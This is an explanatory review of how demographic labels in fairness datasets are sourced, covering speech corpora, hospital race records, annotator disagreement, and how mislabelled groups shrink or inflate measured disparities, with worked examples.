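Sheppard and colleagues state that the gender labels in all six of these datasets were self-provided. The creators of Fair-Speech and Common Voice do describe their labels this way, but the audit includes no supporting quotation from the documentation of the other four. Sheppard and colleagues also use the term inconsistently. Their summary table has "self-provided" only for datasets with free-text answers and "binary" for Fair-Speech, so someone who read only the table might conclude that Fair-Speech's labels came from a third party.

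### How Fair-Speech came to have no non-binary speakers

Fair-Speech is a Meta dataset of about 26,500 voice commands, made specifically for fairness evaluations. Sheppard and colleagues describe its gender categories as strictly binary, then say in the next paragraph that speakers could identify outside the binary. Both statements seem to be correct, but they apply to different stages of the work.

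The released data has 593 speakers, of whom 321 are female and 272 are male. However, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) mention in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* that some participants identified as non-binary, so participants must have had some way to give that answer. The team had few recordings from them and left them out "to not show skewed results". Sheppard and colleagues quote this explanation, but their reference leads to a paper about a different Meta dataset.

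Veliche and colleagues don't report how many non-binary speakers they left out. The number was probably below 17, the size of the smallest group they kept, Middle Eastern or North African speakers. An error rate for so few speakers would be unreliable, which is a good reason not to publish one but a weaker reason to withhold the recordings. Meta could have released the recordings with a warning, unless the speakers were so few that others could have identified them. It could have published the number of speakers either way.

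Veliche and colleagues also recorded some people aged 66 or over, but left them out of Fair-Speech because there were too few. Their age bands start at 18, so they probably never recruited children. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), which uses Fair-Speech to test several systems, points out that the dataset lacks children and old adults, the two age groups whose speech is most likely to cause different error rates.

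### How Common Voice came to have almost none

Sheppard and colleagues report that Common Voice 22.0 has no contributors who openly identify as transgender or non-binary. But Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), the datasheet for a later English release, lists 11 transgender and 17 non-binary speakers among 99,724. It seems unlikely that all 28 joined or changed their labels after version 22.0, since Sanchez and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that a small percentage of Common Voice speakers identify as trans, non-binary or intersex, though they did not say in which languages.

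Rounding is another possible explanation. The recordings with these two labels make up 557 of about 2.6 million clips, or 0.02%. The gender table in Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* gives whole percentages of clips and has rows only for male, female and undefined. Anyone who worked from a summary like this would find no transgender or non-binary speakers, even if the full data contained some. Sheppard and colleagues don't explain how they counted.

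Twenty-eight speakers are hardly more useful than none for a fairness evaluation. A bigger problem is that 77,894 speakers (78%) did not state a gender. The audit calculates its percentages from all speakers, so it counts anyone who left the question blank as not queer. Among the 21,830 who declared a gender, the queer share in version 25.0 is about 0.13%, and we don't know the gender of the other 78%.

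Some of those blanks were originally answers of "other". According to Mozilla's *Expanding gender options on Common Voice*, the original form offered "other" alongside "male" and "female", though Sanchez and colleagues don't mention that option. Release statistics from Common Voice (2022) put "other" at 2% of English clips, or roughly 41,000 recordings. When Mozilla introduced more options in February 2024, it kept the "male" and "female" answers under slightly longer names but reset "other" to "No Information", so as not to assume why people had chosen it.

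This decision was considerate, because people may have chosen "other" for many reasons. It also moved these speakers into the unspecified group unless they went back and chose a new label. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Attanasio and colleagues that used the older labels to test several speech models. Every model did worse for speakers who had chosen "other", although there were only 8 to 86 of them per language. Researchers repeating this test on a newer release would lack most of the labels they needed.

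### What a count of zero can mean

These two cases show why a count of zero is hard to interpret. Suppose researchers record *N* people. Let *p* be the share of them who are non-binary, *s* the share of non-binary people whose label records this, and *k* the share of those records that the creators keep. Then

number of non-binary speakers in the released data = *N* × *p* × *s* × *k*

If *p*, *s* or *k* is zero, the result is zero, and the result alone doesn't show which of them is zero. The labelling source matters because it largely determines *s*. With self-reported labels, *s* is zero if the form has no suitable option and low if people don't feel safe answering. If annotators choose between "male" and "female", *s* is zero no matter who is in the recordings.

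Each explanation calls for a different remedy:

| Why the count is zero | What would help |
|---|---|
| No non-binary people took part (*p* = 0) | Recruit through people and groups they trust |
| They took part but did not disclose it (*s* = 0) | Explain how the answers will be used, and limit who can see them |
| The form had no suitable option (*s* = 0) | Change the form and ask the same people again |
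| An annotator chose from two options (*s* = 0) | Ask the speakers, or rename the column "perceived gender" |
| The creators removed the records (*k* = 0) | Restore them if the speakers agree, or publish how many there were |

A researcher who had the Fair-Speech recordings and their gender column, but no documentation, could not rule out any of the five explanations. They might assume that no non-binary people took part and spend money recruiting some. Or they might decide that an annotator had guessed everyone's gender, and pay to contact the speakers again.

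Learning that the labels were self-reported rules out the annotator as the explanation but leaves the other four. To narrow those to removal, the researcher also needs to know that some participants identified as non-binary, which shows that they took part, could give this answer and were willing to. Meta already had the recordings but would still have needed more speakers to measure a disparity reliably. The next team would at least know that Meta's recruitment and form had worked for some non-binary people.

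A small dataset may have no non-binary speakers by chance, even if every label is accurate and the creators keep every record. If 1% of the people the creators might have recruited are non-binary, and recruitment is random, the probability of finding none among *N* speakers is 0.99 to the power of *N*. That is 79% for the 24 speakers in L2-ARCTIC, 30% for the 120 in English Dialects, and only 0.3% for the 593 in Fair-Speech. Chance could therefore easily explain a count of zero in L2-ARCTIC, but a zero in Fair-Speech would be reason to suspect another cause.

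### Datasets that only look balanced

An unknown labelling source can also make a dataset seem more representative than it is. Creators of test sets often want equal numbers of people from each group to make error rates easier to compare. If the data has no group labels, an annotator or a model must supply them. The creators can then add or discard items until the groups are the same size. The labels will be balanced even if the people in the data would describe themselves differently.

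Suppose a team collects portraits until annotators have labelled 500 people "Middle Eastern" and 500 "Latino", but 100 of the first group would call themselves Latino and 50 of the second would call themselves Middle Eastern. By their own descriptions, the dataset has 450 Middle Eastern and 550 Latino people. With 100 errors in each direction, the labels and people's own descriptions would both give 500 in each group, but a fifth of each group would be mislabelled. Labels can also hide non-binary people. If annotators sort 1,000 faces into 500 men and 500 women, the totals don't show whether anyone fits neither category.

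Readers who know where a dataset's demographic labels came from can interpret its balance correctly. FairFace's creators wanted a dataset balanced by race, gender and age, and they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge all three from photographs. The dataset's balance therefore reflects how those workers saw people, and Fabris and colleagues recommend calling such race labels "perceived race". The race groups in Racial Faces in the Wild came from a commercial face-analysis program, so an even split between them reflects the program's classifications.

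For some attributes, an observer is a suitable source of labels. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark has a balanced mix of politicians from three African and three European countries, and a surgical dermatologist assigned each person a type on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour. Fabris and colleagues accept this because skin colour is visible in a way that race is not. A claim that the benchmark is balanced by skin type is therefore better supported than a claim that a set of photographs is balanced by race.

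### When self-report hides people

Asking people directly solves only part of the problem. Sheppard and colleagues found that speakers in most of the speech datasets could choose only one gender from a fixed list. In Common Voice, the choices include "female/feminine" and "transgender", so a transgender woman has to choose between them. If three transgender women choose "female/feminine" and one chooses "transgender", an auditor will count one transgender speaker instead of four. Mozilla writes that its labels are not mutually exclusive, but speakers can pick only one in their profiles.

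Casual Conversations V2 avoids this difficulty by offering separate options for transgender women and transgender men, but someone who is both transgender and non-binary must still leave out one or the other. In A Palette of Transmasculine Voices, where speakers described themselves in their own words, some combined trans, non-binary and masculine terms. Sheppard and colleagues add that a restrictive list may discourage people from taking part, which would reduce *p* as well as *s*.

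EdAcc was the only one of the six datasets to let speakers write their own answer. Free text preserves more of what people say about themselves, but evaluators need groups before they can compare error rates. Someone then has to decide whether "trans masculine" and "non-binary man" belong in the same group, which is a third-party judgement about a self-reported label. If the creators publish the original answers along with the groups, later users can distinguish the speakers' descriptions from the researchers' categories.

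## Comparisons of self-reports with labels given by others

A missing labelling source would matter little if every source gave the same labels. Several teams have tested whether they do by having two sources label the same people or texts and counting the differences. How often the labels differ depends a good deal on what the label describes and who is being labelled.

### Emotions in social media posts

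In most datasets of emotional text, annotators read a post and judge what its author was expressing. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared such judgements with the authors' own. The researchers recruited people in the United States through Connect, a crowdwork platform, and asked each for screenshots of at least five of their own social media posts from the past 12 months. From a list of 27 emotions and "neutral", participants ticked all those they believed each of their posts expressed. The final dataset had 729 posts by 123 authors.

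Six annotators from the same platform then labelled each post from the screenshot, using the same list. Three of them shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the author on at least two of these traits. Five language models did the same task: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, and current ones may score differently. Li and colleagues kept the labels that a majority chose within each group of annotators and among the models.

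They scored these labels with F1, which combines two measures. Suppose the authors ticked "pride" for 40 posts, the annotators ticked it for 30, and 14 posts appear in both sets. Precision is the share of the annotators' 30 posts that the authors also ticked, 14/30 or 0.47. Recall is the share of the authors' 40 posts that the annotators also ticked, 14/40 or 0.35. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

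which comes to 0.40 here. F1 reaches 1 only if both sides tick exactly the same posts. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all 28 categories, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as joy.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro F1, 28 categories | Macro F1, 7 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who shared the author's traits | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
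| Annotators who did not | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Averaged over the 28 categories, the human annotators missed more than two-thirds of the labels that authors had given, and most of the labels the annotators gave did not match the author's. The models did better only on recall, the share of the authors' labels that they found, partly because they chose more emotions, often more than the author had. Majority voting also lowered the human scores. If three annotators each have a 40% chance of noticing an emotion, and they judge independently, at least two will notice it only 35% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than the humans did, so a vote among them probably lost fewer labels.

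Annotators who resembled a post's author identified the author's emotions slightly better than those who didn't, with average F1 scores of 0.30 and 0.28 when the team scored annotators individually. The gap was much larger when the team took a majority vote on each post, with a median F1 of 0.29 for the similar annotators and 0 for the others. For at least half of the posts, then, the dissimilar annotators' majority vote included none of the author's emotions. Much of that larger gap comes from the voting. We can't tell which shared trait helped, and the study had no Black or Asian authors over 43. Telling the models the author's age group, gender and race made a statistically significant difference to their F1 scores but left the median about the same.

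All these scores measure agreement with the author's own label, which is taken as the truth. That is reasonable for an emotion, since nobody else has direct access to it, but the authors' labels have weaknesses too. Some authors labelled posts they had written nearly a year before. They had to choose the emotions that the post expressed, which may differ from what they felt while writing it. They also labelled each post only once, so their consistency is unknown. If they had labelled the same posts again a month later and matched their earlier answers with a macro F1 of 0.60, readers could hardly be expected to do much better than that, and a score of 0.32 would look less poor.

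Because the list of 28 emotions includes near-synonyms, an author who ticks "joy" and a reader who ticks "excitement" count as disagreeing. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the emotions merged into seven categories. The scores rose (last column of the table) but stayed far below 1, so near-synonyms explain only part of the mismatch.

Some posts gave readers few clues to the author's feelings. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. Li and colleagues also reviewed the authors' labels and judged that 9.2% had no reasonable connection to the post. They kept these labels in the analysis, which was right, because discarding every self-report that puzzles a reader would guarantee better scores for readers. The study is good evidence that authors and readers produce different labels, but weaker evidence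 of how badly readers misjudge what authors feel, because it is unknown how consistently authors label their own posts.

### Race and ethnicity in hospital records

People probably answer questions about their own race more consistently than questions about their old posts, so their answers about race are a better standard for checking other labels. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, cite comparisons of hospital records with patients' own answers. At two New York clinics, 33% and 22% of patients described their race or ethnicity differently from the clinic's registration database. In one New York City healthcare system, the same was true of 66.5% of the patients who recorded their own details.

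The first two figures come from *Validity of Racial/Ethnic Classifications in Medical Records Data* (Moscou, Anderson and colleagues, 2003), an exploratory study of two primary care clinics affiliated with the same hospital, Montefiore Medical Center. The study can't support an estimate for hospitals in general, and it is more than twenty years old. But the difference between the clinics suggests that accuracy can vary within a single organisation.

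The 66.5% comes from *Challenges With Quality of Race and Ethnicity Data in Observational Databases* (Polubriaginof, Ryan and colleagues, 2019), which compared administrative records with patients' answers on paper surveys. It describes 66% of patients as giving information "discrepant with the EHR", the electronic health record. Tsalidis and colleagues write that these patients selected different categories from those in the record, but the figure may include patients who wrote, for example, "Black" where the record had "unknown". Race or ethnicity was unknown for 57% of the system's 2.4 million patients. If the survey respondents had unknown entries at the same rate, and all of these counted as discrepant, only about 9% of respondents would have had a conflicting category in the record.

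Slides from HANYS, New York State's hospital association, compare survey answers with hospital records. The answers matched the record for 88% of patients, filled a gap in it for 7% and contradicted it for 5%. Gaps are visible and easier for a hospital to reduce than contradictions. NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital system, raised the share of patients with an informative entry from 59% in 2021 to 81% in 2023, though this alone doesn't show that the new entries are correct.

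### Which patients the records get wrong

Overall match rates can be high even when records are often wrong for some groups of patients. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, a study of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, compared race as staff had recorded it by observation with race as veterans later reported it, and found that the two agreed for over 95% of patients. *Race and ethnicity* made a similar comparison for 788 women in a study of preventive mastectomy, and 758 of 817 classifications matched. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* found a higher error rate when it compared the records of 206 children in an emergency department with their parents' answers, with errors for 56 of them.

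Results broken down by group show whom these errors affect. Most of the percentages below are sensitivities, meaning the share of a group's self-identified members whose records also place them in that group.

| People compared | Groups with mostly correct records | Groups with poor records |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | White 97.6%, African American 94.0% | Other minority groups, from 26.6% to 83.0% |
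| 788 women | White, Asian and Black, all above 86% | Latina, between 64% and 69% |
| 206 children | Non-Hispanic White and Black, both above 92% | Multiracial, 0 of 17 |

Labels can therefore be accurate on average but very poor for small groups. For example, a hospital might have 950 White or Black patients and 50 others. If its records are right for 97% of the first group and 50% of the second, they are right for about 95% of all patients. The veterans study sensibly concludes that the observers' labels are acceptable for comparing African American patients with everyone else, but not for research on the smaller groups separately.

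Records can also be inaccurate for Black patients. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study by Klinger and colleagues in which records identified only 70.9% of patients who called themselves Black and 83.8% of those who called themselves Hispanic. The records very rarely assigned either label to anyone else. Most people recorded as Black therefore presumably were Black, but the recorded group was too small.

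### Clerks and menus

Part of the problem is that hospital clerks often guessed a patient's race or ethnicity from appearance or surname, according to research cited by Tsalidis and colleagues. Many staff feel uncomfortable asking because the question might seem intrusive or offensive. In one survey, 28% of patients did not want to give this information to a clerk.

Guessing works better for some groups than for others. According to *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, a study in Albuquerque, New Mexico, observers agreed less about people who were not African or European American. They relied on names to identify Hispanic and Asian people. A clerk who relies on names will tend to miss a Hispanic man called Miller, or an Asian woman who has taken her husband's English surname. The observers used skin colour mainly to identify European Americans,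 but a clerk elsewhere might use it differently.

Mismatches also arise when patients and clerks choose from different lists of options. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* describes three children's health systems whose software offered 17, 6 and 49 options for race. A patient who fits an exact description on the longest list may have to choose a broad category, or "other", on the shortest. If researchers use a different list from the clerk's, they can find a mismatch even when the clerk made no mistake. The researchers in this study avoided the problem by printing each system's own options on the form they gave to parents.

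The layout of the question can have the same effect. In the emergency department study, parents answered a single question that combined race and ethnicity. Sixteen of them ticked "Hispanic" without choosing a race, and all 16 of their children count as misidentified. If the hospital's software had separate fields for race and ethnicity, a clerk may have entered a race that the parent would not have chosen, or the two systems may just have divided the same information differently. In a project that pooled data from several hospitals, Tsalidis and colleagues found a related problem with multiracial patients, because some sites had a "multiracial" option while others let patients tick every race that applied.

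Staff may also assume that a child has the same race as whichever parent is present. Of the 29 children in the emergency department whose race or ethnicity differed from that of the parent who answered, 23 had incorrect records. *Health plan administrative records versus birth certificate records* found the same mistake in a large US health plan. Correcting it and filling in missing entries would have raised sensitivity from 66.4% to 95.7%. Neither source was the child's own answer. Studies of children nearly always use a parent's report as the standard, but this is also a label given by someone else, and a multiracial teenager might answer differently.

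### Labels that arrive late

A hospital may record a patient's race too late to use it when comparing groups. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) measured this delay for 5.3 million adult patients of family doctors in all 50 US states. Each update to a patient's file was dated, so the team could tell when race was first recorded. It was recorded late for 73% of patients, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days.

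To see how this affects comparisons, they studied about 1.78 million patients from the first quarter of 2018, only 59% of whom had a recorded race when the quarter ended. They calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group at that point, then added the races that doctors' practices supplied later and repeated the calculation. They kept the medical data fixed, so any change came from the added races. The early national estimates were off by 2.15 percentage points on average. In individual practices, 13.39% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the later data showed a gap of more than 5 points.

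Leaving out patients with late labels distorts the results because those patients were older on average, visited more often and had more of the conditions and procedures that the team counted. Inferring the missing races from names and addresses did not reliably remove the errors.

Gosciak and colleagues treat the completed data as final and do not check it against patients' own answers, so the study does not measure whether the recorded races were correct. They exclude about 900,000 people whose race was never recorded or was impossible to interpret. They also define delay without regard to the source of the label. A label that a clerk gets by asking the patient at the third visit therefore counts as late, even though it is probably better than a clerk's guess at the first visit, which counts as on time.

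### Comparing groups under both labels

Finding out whether mismatched labels would change a comparison between groups requires running the comparison with each set of labels, not just counting the mismatches. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* did something close to this for severe maternal morbidity (life-threatening complications of pregnancy and birth) in Florida. Misclassification made little difference to statewide rates, except for American Indian and Alaska Native women, whose rate came out too high. The same labels could still mislead a hospital checking its own record, because in individual hospitals misclassification led to underestimates for White, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander women, with the Hispanic rate most affected.

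These were rates of illness, not errors by an AI system, and hospital staff can use names and conversations as well as faces. A fairness evaluation of face or speech technology would therefore need its own comparison. Casual Conversations, a collection of videos made for such evaluations, could be a starting point. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the people filmed reported their own age and gender, while annotators judged their skin tone. If annotators also guessed age and gender from the same videos, a tester could calculate a system's error rates once with the self-reports and once with the annotators' guesses.

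These comparisons require the cooperation of the people described, because only they can supply self-reports. Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Imperfect Inferences*, were able to study inferred race because Uber users had reported their own demographics and agreed to share them for research.

### Whether annotators' backgrounds change target labels

A self-report cannot settle whether a comment is offensive, because the commenter may have meant no harm and readers may reasonably disagree. Li and colleagues accept third-party labels for toxicity because the task benefits from a range of perceptions. Users of the data need to know whether other annotators would have given different labels.

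Schumann and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues, who had African American and LGBTQ annotators label the toxicity of online conversations and found differences between pools of annotators. Even a moderate difference can have a large effect on the final label if researchers take a majority vote. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another would call a comment offensive. Three annotators drawn at random from the first group will label it offensive by majority 65% of the time, compared with 22% for three from the second, so the vote widens the gap from 30 percentage points to 43.

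Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tried to measure how much of the disagreement in real datasets follows such group lines. They used four datasets in which annotators had reported their own demographics. Two contain toxic or hateful comments, with about five annotators per comment. The other two, DICES-350 and DICES-990, contain conversations with chatbots, with roughly 70 to 120 annotators per conversation.

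Their measure of polarisation is based on the bar chart of ratings for one item. It is 0 if the ratings form a single peak and 1 if they form two equally high peaks with a gap between them. If men all rate a comment 1 out of 5 and women all rate it 5, the comment is polarised overall but not within either group, so gender explains the split.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos first tested whether any division of the annotators could explain each comment's polarisation, by searching for a group of at least three annotators with no polarisation among themselves. In the two datasets with few annotators, many comments had no such group. They call the polarisation that remains "inherent polarization", which no known or hidden trait of those annotators can explain. In the DICES datasets, they found such a group for every comment.

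This contrast probably reflects the number of annotators more than their characters. If five annotators rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three of them will have a gap in their ratings, which the measure counts as polarisation. With eleven annotators and a five-point scale, at least three must give the same rating, and those three have a polarisation of 0 by definition. A conversation with 70 annotators will therefore always pass the test, however deeply they disagree. The result is a good reason not to explain disagreement about a single comment from five ratings, but it doesn't show that the disagreement has no social cause.

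For whole datasets, the paper introduces a score called apunim. Let *P(g)* be the average polarisation within group *g*, and *P₀* the average within random groups of matching size. Then

apunim(*g*) = (*P(g)* − *P₀*) / (1 − *P₀*)

A score near 0 means the group is no more or less divided than a random selection of annotators. Many groups had scores that differed significantly from 0, but most of these scores were small. In DICES-990, men scored 0.028 and women −0.025. Gender mattered more in one of the datasets with few annotators, where women scored −0.244. African American annotators scored −0.043 in DICES-350, 0.091 in DICES-990 and 0.207 in the largest collection of comments. The highest score, 0.532, was for transgender annotators, but it is based on only 31 annotations.

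The sign of these scores is hard to interpret. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos read a positive score as disagreement between the group and other annotators, and a negative one as disagreement inside the group. Their formula implies the reverse, because if women agree among themselves, *P(g)* is low and the score is negative. Under either reading, the sign for African American annotators changes between two datasets with very similar material. They conclude that ethnicity and gender are consistent causes of polarisation, which seems too strong for scores this small and variable.

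Annotators' backgrounds can change labels for offensiveness, by an amount that varies with the group and the material. Knowing that an annotator is a woman does little to help predict how she will rate a particular comment. Dataset creators should still report who the annotators were, because without that information nobody can check whether a group effect exists in their data. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that about 20 annotators per item are enough for a reasonably reliable check, though only the DICES datasets had enough annotators to test this properly.

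### What a mismatch means

The hospital studies count every mismatch as an error in the record, because they take the patient's answer as correct. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give a general argument for doing so. Race and gender are contested concepts whose meaning varies between cultures and over time, and a label is an attempt to measure them. They argue that people should ideally report these attributes themselves, which limits the potential for harmful errors. They warn that inferring the attributes from other information is likely to cause harm even when researchers are careful and well-intentioned.

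Schumann and colleagues think the choice between self-reports and labels given by others depends on whether the question is about people's identities or how others perceive them. On this view, a clerk's record that contradicts the patient may still correctly record how the clerk perceived the patient. If doctors take pain less seriously in patients they perceive as Black, the clerk's impression could predict a patient's treatment better than the patient's own answer.

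Hiring discrimination based on appearance is a strong case for using perceived labels. If a recruiter rejects applicants who look Native American in their photographs, an applicant who identifies as Native American but looks White to the recruiter will escape this discrimination. Grouping applicants by self-report would mix such people with those the recruiter did reject for their appearance, and could make the discrimination look milder than it is. However, labels from crowdworkers in another country may be a poor substitute for the recruiter's own perception. Self-reports are still necessary to find out how Native American applicants fare overall, including those whom recruiters do not recognise as such.

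Jacobs and Wallach are clearly right in the case of a voice system that misgenders callers. Suppose an automated phone line addresses people as "sir" or "madam" according to their voice. Whether it has made a mistake depends on the caller's gender, which only the caller can confirm. If listeners supplied the test labels, both they and the system might label a woman with a deep voice "male", and the test would count the misgendering as a correct answer. Schumann and colleagues' rule leads to the same choice here, because the question is about identity. Listeners' labels could still show whether the system makes more mistakes than people do.

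Skin tone in face detection doesn't fit either position as neatly. People of the same race can have very different skin tones, so self-reported race would be a poor way to group the photographs. Annotators can instead match each face to a colour scale, and Schumann and colleagues had them use the ten-point Monk Skin Tone scale. Their results show that the chosen tone also depends on the annotator. Five photographers in India and five in the United States labelled the same 38 pictures and differed significantly on three. In the two cases the paper describes in detail, the Indian photographers chose lighter tones, mostly 3 to 5, while the Americans chose 5 to 7. Three differences is not much more than chance would produce, but the team also found systematic regional differences in a much larger pool of crowdworkers.

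The annotators' instructions also matter. Schumann and colleagues wanted skin tone labels that did not change with the lighting, and they chose photographers partly because photographers are used to correcting for it. Dermatologists in a pilot study were more likely to try to judge the skin underneath the clothes. Labels corrected for lighting are suitable for testing whether a detector fails more often on people with dark skin. An engineer who wants to know why the detector missed a face in one dim photograph may learn more from the brightness of the face in the picture, which these labels are meant to exclude.

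## What mislabelled groups do to a measured disparity

Clerks, annotators and formulas often assign people to groups they would not choose for themselves. The effect on a measured disparity depends on how many people are misplaced, how large the groups are, and whether the system makes more mistakes on the misplaced people than on others. In the examples below, a person's true group is the one they report, but the same arithmetic applies if the evaluator cares instead about how onlookers see people.

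### Mislabelling unrelated to the system's errors

Suppose a face recogniser fails on 10% of the 1,000 people in group A and 30% of the 100 people in group B. The true disparity is 20 percentage points. Annotators label the photographs, and they put 10% of A's members in B and 20% of B's members in A. If the misplaced people are typical of their true groups, the recogniser fails on 10 of the 100 misplaced members of A and 6 of the 20 misplaced members of B. An evaluator who uses the annotators' labels would find this:

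| | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 900 from A + 20 from B = 920 | 90 + 6 = 96 | 10.4% |
| Labelled B | 80 from B + 100 from A = 180 | 24 + 10 = 34 | 18.9% |

The measured disparity is about 8.5 points, less than half the true one.

To see why, let *a* be P(truly A | labelled A), the share of people labelled A who belong there, and let *b* be P(truly B | labelled B). Write *e*(A) and *e*(B) for the true error rates. Each labelled group is a mixture of the two true groups, so

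error rate of people labelled A = *a* × *e*(A) + (1 − *a*) × *e*(B)

error rate of people labelled B = *b* × *e*(B) + (1 − *b*) × *e*(A)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

measured disparity = (*a* + *b* − 1) × true disparity

In the example, *a* is 900/920, or 0.978, and *b* is 80/180, or 0.444. The multiplier is therefore 0.423, and 0.423 × 20 is 8.5.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) derived this result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* for developers training fair models with unreliable group labels. A developer who wants a true disparity of at most 5 points can aim for a measured disparity of at most 5 times the multiplier, which would be 2.1 points here. The result also holds for measures that use only some of the data, such as false alarms on harmless comments, but *a* and *b* then have to be the shares among harmless comments.

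If *a* + *b* is exactly 1, both labelled groups contain the same mixture of people and the labels carry no information. If the labels are any better than that, the multiplier lies between 0 and 1, so mislabelling of this kind can hide a disparity but can't create one or reverse its direction. This result assumes that the system errs equally often on everyone in a true group, whatever their label, and evaluators can't rely on that assumption.

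### Why small groups suffer most

The annotators in the example labelled 80% of group B correctly, yet most of the people they labelled B belong to A, because A is much larger. They mislabelled 10% of A as B, which is 100 people, and correctly labelled 80 members of B.

If B also had 1,000 members, the same mislabelling rates would distort the measured disparity much less. The annotators would label 1,100 people A, 900 of them correctly, and 900 people B, 800 of them correctly. The multiplier would be 0.818 + 0.889 − 1 = 0.707, and the evaluator would measure a disparity of 14.1 points instead of 8.5.

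So an evaluator needs to know what share of the people with a group's label belong to that group. This can be very different from the sensitivity reported in the hospital studies, which is the share of a group's members who have the right label. Records that miss many of a group's members but rarely add outsiders distort a comparison less than their low sensitivity suggests.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. Suppose annotators mislabel only 20 of the 1,100 people in the original example, an accuracy of 98.2%. The measured disparity is 19.6 points if all 20 are members of B labelled A, but 16.7 points if all 20 are members of A labelled B. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under the same assumption, the best classifier for inferring people's groups is sometimes the one whose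 errors fall most unequally on the two groups.

Awasthi and colleagues also tested seven gender classifiers on the Adult census dataset, with accuracies between 82.7% and 84.5%. They used each one to measure how much a separate model's success at identifying high earners differed between men and women. The true disparity was 11.5 points, but the seven estimates ranged from 10.3 to 20.5. The least accurate classifier gave the closest estimate, 12.0.

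Six of the seven estimates were too high. The multiplier can't explain this, because it can only shrink a disparity. The classifiers' mistakes about gender were probably related to the income model's mistakes, which is unsurprising because most of the gender classifiers had access to the same information as the income model, such as occupation and marital status.

### When the labels and the errors are related

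The face recogniser example again has 1,000 people in A and 100 in B, with the same numbers of people mislabelled. This time, the recogniser fails on all 20 mislabelled members of B. It fails on 30 members of B altogether, so only 10 of those failures are among the people labelled B.

The recogniser now makes 90 + 20 = 110 errors on the 920 people labelled A, or 12.0%, and 10 + 10 = 20 errors on the 180 people labelled B, or 11.1%. The evaluator would conclude that it works slightly better for group B, although it fails on B's members three times as often as on A's.

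This can happen when the same appearance misleads both the annotators and the system. Suppose group B is women, and the recogniser tends to match women with short hair to photographs of men. Annotators may take some of the same women for men. The evaluator would then count the recogniser's worst failures on women as failures on men. Blurred or badly lit photographs could have a similar effect, because they make people harder to recognise and to label.

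The relationship can also exaggerate a disparity. Suppose listeners label speakers as native or non-native by accent, and a speech recogniser has trouble with unfamiliar accents. Non-native speakers whom listeners take for native are probably easy to transcribe. Native speakers whom listeners take for non-native may have strong regional accents, which are harder. With the same group sizes as before, suppose the recogniser errs on none of the 20 misplaced members of B and on 60 of the 100 misplaced members of A. The error rate would be 4.3% for the group labelled A and 50% for the group labelled B, so the measured disparity would be 45.7 points instead of 20.

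*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples from lending. In both, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people of race A and 30 of race B, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The evaluator doesn't know anyone's race, so they label everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The first lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for race A and 30% for race B, a disparity of 40 points, but the evaluator measures 100 points. Applying the multiplier would have given 16 points.

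The second lender favours B within each neighbourhood, approving 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich one, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. The true overall disparity is 10 points in A's favour, but the evaluator measures 46 points because, as in the first example, the comparison is between neighbourhoods.

### Inferred race in lending and insurance

US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race except on mortgage applications, so regulators have inferred it with a formula called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The formula starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each race. It multiplies each share by the proportion of that race's population living in the applicant's area, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are White, and the applicant's area is home to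 1 in 10,000 Black Americans and 3 in 10,000 White Americans. The products are in the ratio 0.6 to 1.2, so the formula gives a one-third chance that the applicant is Black. According to Chen and colleagues, regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. The case was controversial, partly because BISG appeared to exaggerate disparities.

To find out why, they analysed about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Mortgage data includes self-reported race, so they could check results based on inferred race against it. The public files don't include surnames, so they inferred race only from the racial composition of each applicant's neighbourhood. This exaggerated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The main reason was that the method could identify Black and Hispanic applicants only in neighbourhoods where their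 own group predominated, and those applicants had lower approval rates than Black and Hispanic applicants living elsewhere.

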